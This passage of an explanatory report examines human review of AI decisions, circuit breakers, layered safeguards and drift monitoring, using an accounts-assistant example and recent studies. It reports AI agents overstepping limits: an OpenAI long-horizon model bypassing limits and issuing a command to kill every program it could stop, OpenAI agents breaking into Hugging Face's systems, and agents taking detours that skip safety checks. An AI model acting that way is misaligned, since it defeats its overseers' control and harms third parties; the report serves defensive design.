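| Germany | 5.7 → 6.7 per 1,000 | Recalls 38.3 → 37.4 per 1,000 | Not given |

The Swedish figures for cancers found and amount of reading come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The AI-supported method found more cancers in all four programmes and reduced reading in every programme with a figure for it. These results are much better evidence for handing cases over than CoDoC's old records, but they apply to a narrow task with a long history of measurement, whereas a firm's tax questions have no second reader or three-year follow-up.

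### How much reviewing an alarm causes

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study of 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. Radiologists first read each mammogram in the usual way, without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided against recall but the AI recommended it, they reviewed the case again with the AI's findings. The study recorded what happened to every such case.

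In 1,345 extra reviews, the reviewers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. That is one extra cancer for about every 122 reviews, a precision of 0.8%.

Such low precision was tolerable because most reviews were very short. Reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the cases and no more than a minute on another 27%. If every timed review took the longest time in its band, the total would be about 18 hours. Two or three people took part in each decision, so these reviews took at most about 54 hours of staff time, or about five hours per cancer.

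In 54% of the dismissed cases, the reviewers had compared the image with an earlier mammogram and found no notable change. Reviewers can settle an alarm faster if the record they need comes with it. For the accounts assistant, that could mean showing a flagged payment next to the supplier's last few invoices.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 dismissals were mistakes, because the three-year follow-up isn't complete. Another human opinion also doesn't always correct the first one. Four of the 11 extra cancers had already gone to arbitration in the routine reading, where the arbitrators decided not to recall the women.

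De Vries and colleagues also simulated using the AI as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman needed no recall. Combined with the extra reviews, this would cut the number of human readings by 31% if one person did each review, by 25% with two and by 19% with three. The simulation assumes that radiologists read equally well whatever their workload.

### Backlogs, alarm fatigue and over-trust

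That assumption can fail when too many cases reach too few people. Suppose the assistant hands over 400 questions a month and each takes an accountant 15 minutes. That is 100 hours of work, but the accountants have only 60. If they keep to 15 minutes, they answer 240 questions and the backlog grows by 160 a month. If they spend nine minutes on each question, they can answer all 400, but they will make more mistakes. With an error rate of 30% instead of 20%, they would get 120 wrong instead of 80, and the overall total would rise from 120 errors to 160.

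The firm would do better to hand over only the 200 most doubtful questions, which would take 50 hours to review and result in 140 errors in total. A threshold therefore has to reflect the reviewers' time as well as the system's accuracy. The firm should also keep some reviewer time spare, because the number of alarms can change. The AI in GEMINI recommended recall for 14.6% of mammograms, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site.

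Some handovers take time without preventing an error. In *Improving the Reliability of Medical Diagnostic Models through Rule-Based Decision Deferral*, Bereska, Marquering and colleagues (2023) found that 17 of the 31 decisions their diagnostic model handed over would have been wrong and the other 14 would have been right.

Alarm fatigue is when people stop examining alarms properly because most are false. The share of failures stopped then depends on the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of alarms that people examine properly. If the monitor catches 80% of bad payments and an employee properly examines half of the alarms, the firm stops about 40% of bad payments. A lower threshold might raise recall to 90%, but if the extra false alarms led the employee to examine only a third, the firm would stop 30%.

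Over-trust is the opposite mistake, in which a reviewer accepts the system's output without checking it. Suppose the accountants receive the assistant's draft with each hard question and approve it unchecked half the time. The drafts are wrong 45% of the time, so the accountants' error rate becomes

0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 20% = 32.5%

They would then make 130 errors on the 400 questions, bringing the total to 170 and halving the benefit of handing the questions over.

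Measurements of these effects are scarce, and none of the screening studies isolates them. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's test of its coding agent, in which paid testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. The test didn't separate fatigue from trust, and the figure can't be applied to radiologists or accountants, but the result makes it unwise to assume that a human reviewer catches most errors.

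GEMINI's routine readers couldn't over-trust the AI because they committed to a decision before they could see its output. The accountants could likewise write down their own answer before opening the assistant's draft. This takes longer than approving a draft, so the firm might reserve it for questions where a mistake is expensive.

### How a software circuit breaker works

People can take over a difficult question, but they can't handle the hundreds of calls a minute that fail when a service goes down. A software circuit breaker handles these failed calls. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes it as a proxy with three states.

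| State | What happens to a call | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes through, and the breaker counts recent failures | More failures than the limit within a set time |
| Open | It fails at once without reaching the service | A timer runs out |
| Half-open | A few trial calls go through | Enough successes in a row close the breaker; any failure reopens it |

As with an electrical switch, "closed" means calls flow. The half-open state prevents a newly recovered service from receiving every waiting call at once.

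The limit has to suit the traffic. Microsoft (2025) gives example settings that open the breaker for 5 seconds if 10% of calls fail within 30 seconds, provided there were at least 100 calls. The accounts assistant makes only a few payments an hour, so it would never reach 100 calls in that time and the breaker would never open. A limit of five failures in 30 seconds could also be out of reach. If calls to a failed payment service take 10 seconds to time out and the assistant makes them one at a time, only three can fail in 30 seconds. The firm should count failures over an hour, or open the breaker after a few consecutive failures.

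While the breaker is open, the calling program needs a fallback. It can use a stored value, try another service, save the request for later or tell the user to come back. The right choice depends on the task. Yesterday's exchange rate, for example, is good enough for a rough estimate but not for an invoice. Saving payments for later is risky because a payment that timed out may have reached the bank. The program has to check before repeating it, or the firm may pay twice. For the same reason, the trial call should be a harmless status request rather than a transfer.

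Microsoft also recommends a manual override so that an administrator can open or close the breaker. It warns against using one breaker for several independent providers. If the firm uses two banks, a fault at one shouldn't block payments through the other.

### Agents that find another route

When a call fails, an LLM agent may improvise, whereas an ordinary program does what its programmers specified. In the fault tests in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), agents switched to a different tool after 57% of failed calls, retried the same tool after 21% and stopped making calls after 22%. These averages mostly reflect one of the three software frameworks, which made far more calls than the others. In the other two, agents switched tools after only a third of failures.

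Switching to another tool can be useful when a breaker opens. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that gives every tool its own breaker and routes the agent's work around any tool whose breaker is open. After a successful trial call, the program gradually returns the tool to full use over several calls.

A new route may also skip a safety check that the old one included, which is the subject of *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026). If the accounts assistant's usual payment tool confirms new bank details and a backup tool doesn't, opening the breaker on the usual tool makes a fraudulent payment easier. The firm can prevent this by putting the check in the payment system, where every route has to pass it.

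Breakers work well for temporary faults in a service, but *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that they don't distinguish a time-out from a badly written request or a wrong choice of tool. If the assistant sends the bank a malformed account number five times, waiting 30 seconds won't fix the error.

### Testing breakers with deliberate faults

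Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, measured how well breakers stop a fault from spreading between the components of an AI system. Their test system had six components, including a document search, a language model and a program that runs tools. They caused 23 kinds of fault, such as slowing down a tool or corrupting data, and ran each one 100 times with and without breakers. A breaker opened after five failures in 30 seconds and sent a prepared fallback response to the components that depended on the failed one.

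Breakers reduced the average number of components a fault reached by 89%, from 3.8 to 0.4. The check added less than 2 milliseconds per call in normal operation. Once open, a breaker stayed open for 30 seconds.

An effect this large is plausible for faults that produce clear errors, since a breaker cuts the connection. The exact number is less certain. A mean of 0.4 implies that the fault was counted as reaching no component in at least 60% of trials, yet a breaker can't open until five calls have failed. Paul and Nandy don't explain how they counted the effects of those five calls. They also report only the average over all faults, so it is unclear whether breakers worked on each kind.

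Faults that produce no error message are harder to handle. Paul and Nandy collected 150 incident reports from real systems, and in 51% of them the system passed all its health checks while giving wrong output. They therefore say that a breaker for an AI system has to monitor output quality as well as error codes. Such a breaker needs a quality score and a threshold, so it can raise false alarms. Paul and Nandy give no false-alarm rate, and a breaker that often cuts off a healthy service could do more harm than the faults it guards against.

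The margin of error of 4 percentage points reflects repeated runs on one test system, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary on other systems. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that they didn't test in live use and that real systems may have 20 or more components. They report that systems with at least three of their protective measures recovered in 8.4 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with monitoring alone. They didn't compare their measures with making a program wait longer after each failed attempt, which many teams already do.

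One incident in the paper can't have happened quite as described. A threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when it passed from Python to TypeScript, and then failed an equality test. In the standard number format of both languages, those are the same number. This doesn't affect the breaker experiment, but it is a reason to want the raw logs, and the paper gives no address for them.

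In another of the incidents, an agent system kept retrying a failing tool and ran up $2,400 in charges over a weekend. A simple limit could have reduced the charges. The tool was returning malformed data, so a breaker would have stopped the loop only if it counted malformed replies as failures.

### Shutting off a whole model

Sometimes an operator has to stop a model altogether and decide when to restart it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined 40 laws and other governance documents on AI. Seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully sets out when it may resume. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system.

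A shut-off can also affect far more users than it was meant to. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government had cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, and Anthropic restored access in stages after training a classifier to block it.

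OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is a rare account of a developer pausing and restarting a model. A limited group inside the company used the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods. It took unwanted actions that pre-release tests had not revealed. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

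OpenAI paused internal use and made three changes before resuming it. It built new tests from the failures it had observed, trained the model to follow its instructions during long tasks, and added a runtime monitor that checks the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the session and may let it continue if the alarm was false. Over-trust is a risk because the person making that decision wants the task finished.

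To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity, but it gave no counts. The recreations were imperfect, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the test is weak evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of failure.

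The severity ratings are open to question too. One of the misses was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran and did no damage. A rating based on what it could have done would surely have been higher.

After this test, OpenAI restored limited internal access under continued monitoring, and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. This report covers only this model in monitored use. Perez recounts that in the same month, other OpenAI agents in a test with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Hugging Face detected and stopped them.

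The first version of the new monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt less often. The company hasn't said how many harmless sessions the monitor paused before or after the change.

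## Testing the defences together and keeping them reliable

The accounts firm can apply several defences to the same payment. Fixed rules might check the supplier and the amount, and a language model might then review the transfer before the money leaves. More bad payments will get past both defences if the two tend to miss the same ones.

### When miss rates multiply

The chance that two layers both miss a bad payment is

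P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two layers each miss 10% of bad payments and their misses are independent, 1% of bad payments get through both. If the second layer instead misses 60% of the bad payments that get past the first, 6% get through. Each layer can still miss 10% overall in both cases, so the firm can't detect the difference by testing them separately.

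Extra layers help less when a single cause can disable all of them at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety systems at the Large Hadron Collider, points out that even a rare shared cause can account for most of the combined failure rate. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of bad payments would together miss 0.1%. If all three rely on the same supplier record, and that record is wrong for 1% of bad payments, they miss about 1.1%.

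Independence is hard to achieve even without a shared record. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, they compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

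These percentages don't show how often two models are wrong on the same question, so they can't go into the formula above. They still matter to a firm that checks one model's answers by asking another, because two models that make the same mistake will agree. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the less accurate ones, partly because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

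Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, directly measured how often layers of defence missed the same dangerous actions. The test used 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One layer consisted of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Layers | Missed separately | Expected together if independent | Missed together |
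|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Each judge also missed about half of the cases the other missed. Yang calculates that the two judges together performed about as well as 1.3 independent layers (ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105)). Pairing judges from different companies had no clear advantage over pairing judges from the same company. The rules and the judge together performed about as well as two independent layers, plausibly because the rules don't use a language model.

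The rules had an easier test than the judges, because their developers had tuned them on many of these actions. On a separate set that the developers hadn't tuned them for, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions. So a layer can be independent of the others and still catch too little to be useful. Yang also stresses that finding no dependence between the rules and the judges doesn't prove there is none.

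Improving one layer may not improve the combined defence. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

Some of the overlap comes from cases that are hard for every defence. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the misses of two probes on the same model had a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean identical misses. The correlation fell to 0.27 after controlling for other measured factors. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on the calculation. If the firm can identify such cases, it should send them to a person instead of adding another judge.

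False alarms add up when either layer can stop a payment, unlike in two-stage screening, where both checks must flag a case. If each of two layers wrongly stops 5% of good payments, together they could stop up to 10%.

### A test plan for the whole system

The firm therefore has to test its defences in the combination it will use. For the accounts assistant, the test could work as follows.

1. Divide past tasks into three sets with different suppliers and different kinds of request. Use one for training, another for setting thresholds and the last for the final test.
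2. Fix every threshold, the response to each alarm and the way the layers combine before running the final test.
3. Include plenty of harmless tasks, some of which look suspicious, such as a payment to a supplier that really has changed banks.
4. Run each task from start to finish with all the defences on, and record whether it ended in success, a safe stop or harm.
5. Repeat the tasks with no defences, with random alarms at the same rate, and with each layer removed in turn.

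Comparing a monitor with random alarms shows how much of its benefit comes from prediction, as the comparison with random stopping did for ProbGuard. Beating random alarms can be hard, and monitors in the RESCUE robot experiments usually failed to do so.

Counting whole runs matters because false alarms accumulate over a run's scores, as they do over the tokens of a reply. If a harmless run has ten scores, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40% if the scores are independent and could be anywhere from 5% to 50% if they are not.

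Tests against a fixed set of attacks overstate how well a defence protects against adversaries who adapt to it.

### High AUROC but few failures caught

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) used a similar plan to test activation monitors in four settings. Gao set each threshold on separate harmless cases, aiming to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and left it unchanged for the final test. The table shows monitors that combine an activation probe with information from the visible text.

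| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall, 5% limit | Recall, 10% limit | Measured false-alarm rate, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request has high stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| Whether a model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| Whether an agent will follow planted instructions | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| Whether an agent will fail a web task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | – |

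The monitors for high stakes and refusals had excellent AUROCs but missed more than a quarter of cases at the 5% limit. For planted instructions, Gao ran each task ten times and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the harmless attempts. Another monitor in this setting reached an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once.

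A threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced twice that rate on the planted-instruction tasks. This is unlikely to be chance. The activation probe alone flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, and Gao calculates that a result this bad would occur only 0.2% of the time if the test cases resembled those used to set the threshold.

In the web setting, Gao had only 23 harmless tasks, too few to set a threshold. Limiting the false-alarm rate to 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless tasks, and limiting it to 10% takes at least 29. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, so reporting only its 0% false-alarm rate would make it look perfect.

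In the audit's high-stakes setting, adding the activation probe to a text-based monitor raised recall from 38% to 64% at the 5% limit, so such probes can still be useful. The four settings aren't a random sample, and both agent tests used one small model, so the results can't show how often such monitors fail in general. Gao didn't measure how much harm a false alarm does, which the accounts firm would need to know before letting a monitor stop a payment.

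### A fair comparison on unfamiliar requests

A safety router chooses which of several models should answer each request, to reduce harmful output. Evaluators usually compare it with always using the safest single model. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) found in *False Floors* that the result of this comparison can depend on how the evaluators choose that model.

Their main data set contains 393 harmful requests in seven categories, with answers from 44 models. They trained a router on some categories and tested it on the others. The table gives the share of requests that led to harmful output when the router could choose between two models or among all 44.

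| | Two models | 44 models |
|---|---|---|
| Safest single model, chosen on the training categories | 23.0% | 11.3% |
| Router | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Safest single model, chosen using the test results | 18.7% | 0% |

The router does worse than a model chosen using the test results and slightly better than one chosen beforehand. Only the second comparison is fair, because an operator can't know the test results in advance. The slight benefit has little to do with matching requests to models. With two models to choose from, the router sent every test request to the model chosen beforehand in 91% of tests.

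Bhatti and Vaddina also divided the requests at random, so that every category could appear in both training and testing. The advantage of choosing the single model with hindsight was then only 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.5 to 11.3 before. The router's predictions of harm had an AUROC of 0.86 with the random division and 0.65 on unfamiliar categories. A firm that divides its past cases at random could therefore greatly overestimate how well its defence will handle a new kind of request.

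As a further control, they shuffled the predicted risks among requests. This keeps each model's overall range of scores but removes any information about individual requests, much as random alarms do for a monitor. They also tested harmless requests, which the model with the least harmful output refused at 1.62 times the median rate. A test made up only of attacks would not have revealed this drawback.

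The size of the hindsight effect varies widely. Only three of seven safety data sets met the criterion that Bhatti and Vaddina had set for finding such an effect. The size also depends on how answers are labelled. With all 44 models, the gap between the two ways of choosing a single model was 11.3 points when either of two automated judges could label an answer harmful, but 1.2 points when one of those judges labelled the answers alone.

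### What spoils a tuned defence

A defence that passes these tests can get worse without any change to its threshold. In the earlier example, the assistant made far more errors on foreign tax questions than on domestic ones, and 6.7% of all its answers were wrong. If the firm buys a foreign subsidiary and foreign questions rise from a fifth of all questions to half, the overall error rate rises to about 14%, even if the assistant handles each kind of question as before.

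A change to a tool can disable a check. If a software update renames the bank account field, a rule that looks for the old name may find nothing and approve every payment. To find such weaknesses in advance, Rabanser and colleagues rerun an agent's tasks with renamed or reordered fields, tool time-outs and rephrased instructions, then divide the new success rate by the original one. The firm could test its defences under the same changes and divide the new share of failures they catch by the original share.

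Model updates are a particular problem for activation probes because an update can change the internal states a probe reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes again.

| Update | Tests in which AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Tests in which AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
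| Storing the weights with fewer bits | 2% | 0% |
| Further training with LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA training on a model stored with fewer bits | 54% | 14% |

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that predict refusals. Even when AUROC drops only slightly, a probe can miss many more cases at the threshold an operator would use. For high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

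Duan repaired the probes by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which needs no labelled examples. In a further test, this fixed all 111 damaged probes. An operator still needs labelled examples to check whether the repair worked.

Defences that use a separate language model can change in the same way. Yang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, missed 21 of 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless ones. Its successor, Sonnet 5, missed 95 and wrongly flagged 4. Instructions may also matter. An earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6, with different instructions and larger batches, missed 38 and wrongly flagged 6.

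An operator may not know that the model version has changed. In Yang's tests, requests for Claude Opus 5 went to the older Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field in the record of each call. The operator should therefore log both the version it requested and the version that answered each request.

### Noticing a change and recalibrating

Running a fixed set of labelled cases is the quickest way to detect a change in the model or a tool. The firm can do this every week and after every update, and compare the numbers of failures caught and false alarms with earlier results. The set won't reveal a change in the users, because its questions stay the same.

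The share of cases that the system flags or declines can reveal such a change without labels. In the example of the foreign subsidiary, the abstention rate would rise from 40% to about 51%. If a monitor normally flags 50 of 1,000 cases a month, the number would usually vary by chance between about 36 and 64, so 80 flagged cases would justify an investigation.

A steady alarm rate doesn't prove that nothing has changed, since a monitor can catch fewer failures while raising more false alarms. The firm also needs to label a random sample of the cases that passed. If the error rate among them rises from 2% to 6%, a sample of 50 would contain about three errors instead of one, which could easily be chance. In a sample of 300, the expected number of errors would rise from about 6 to 18.

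Duan recommends rechecking activation probes by default after any further training of the model. The accounts firm should also recheck its defences after a change of version, instructions or tools, when it takes on a new group of users, or when one of these measurements leaves its usual range. If performance has fallen, the firm needs one set of recent cases to set a new threshold and another to test it. The statistical guarantees from the old sample no longer apply. Until the firm has enough new cases, it should send the affected questions and payments to a person.

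### Monitoring for failures nobody predicted

Fixed labelled cases can only cover failures that somebody has thought of. A general monitor instead records what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when the system departs from it.

In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested such a monitor on programs that AI agents had written to carry out tasks without further help. The tasks were two arcade games (Seaquest and Kangaroo), a survival game (Craftax), running an online service with the right number of servers, and compiling a daily report from several applications (AppWorld). Once the programs worked well, the researchers changed the environments they ran in. In Seaquest, for example, they made the divers swim away from the player's submarine, which is meant to rescue them. The researchers counted a program as failing if its score fell below half of the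 original.

Over 20 normal runs of each program, the monitor recorded how often each kind of object moved, appeared or vanished and how each number changed, then calculated the normal range of each measurement. Where possible, it also recorded the lowest normal number of successes. During use, it raised an alarm when a value left its range. The table compares the monitor with the checks that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written into its own programs.

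| Task | Failures missed by the program's own checks | Failures missed by the general monitor | General monitor's alarms when nothing had changed | Its alarms when a changed program still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 52% | 5% | 3% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 55% | 18% | 2% | 58% |
| Online service | 64% | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 89% | 61% | 14% | 40% |
| Craftax | 0% | 0% | 68% | 100% |

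On Seaquest, Kangaroo and the online service, the monitor caught most failures and rarely raised an alarm when nothing had changed. But it responds to change whether or not anything fails, so it also flagged more than half of the changed programs that still worked. On Seaquest, only 36% of the changed programs it flagged were failing.

The monitor did badly on the other two tasks. In Craftax it raised an alarm on 68% of normal days, which makes it useless there. In AppWorld it missed most failures because it didn't record the details that had changed, such as data formats and identities. A general monitor can work without anyone predicting the failure, but its designers still have to choose measurements that the failure will affect.

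A much simpler rule worked better where a program could observe its own success. It raised an alarm when the number of successes fell below half the normal average. On Seaquest, Kangaroo and the online service, it missed 7% to 9% of failures and flagged at most 11% of the changed programs that still worked. The rule can't work in AppWorld, where the program can't check whether its report is correct.

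Better instructions also helped some agents write better checks. When Cao and colleagues told Codex that it would be called back to repair its program only if a check failed, the share of failures its checks missed fell from 69% to 6% on new Seaquest programs and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Given the same explanation in AppWorld, three open models wrote checks that still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

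Whether the general monitor's needless alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day periods in which an alarm called the agent to repair its program. In failing Seaquest runs, the program achieved 35% of its normal results without the agent, 46% when its own checks called the agent and 81% when the general monitor did. For the online service, the general monitor called the agent in 83% of periods with a change, about twice as often as the program's own checks did. The general monitor was still the better choice unless each call was as bad as losing more than 3.7 days of normal results. If every alarm had shut the program down instead, the monitor would have stopped many programs that still worked.

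The tasks were all simulated, and Cao and colleagues developed the monitor on Seaquest, so its results there may overstate how well it works. They also measured large, lasting drops in performance, which are easier to detect than a single harmful action. In the accounts department, a general monitor might detect that the assistant has started rejecting far more invoices than usual, and an employee could then look for the cause. A single €18,000 payment to a fraudster might fall within every normal range, so the firm would still need its rule about new account numbers.
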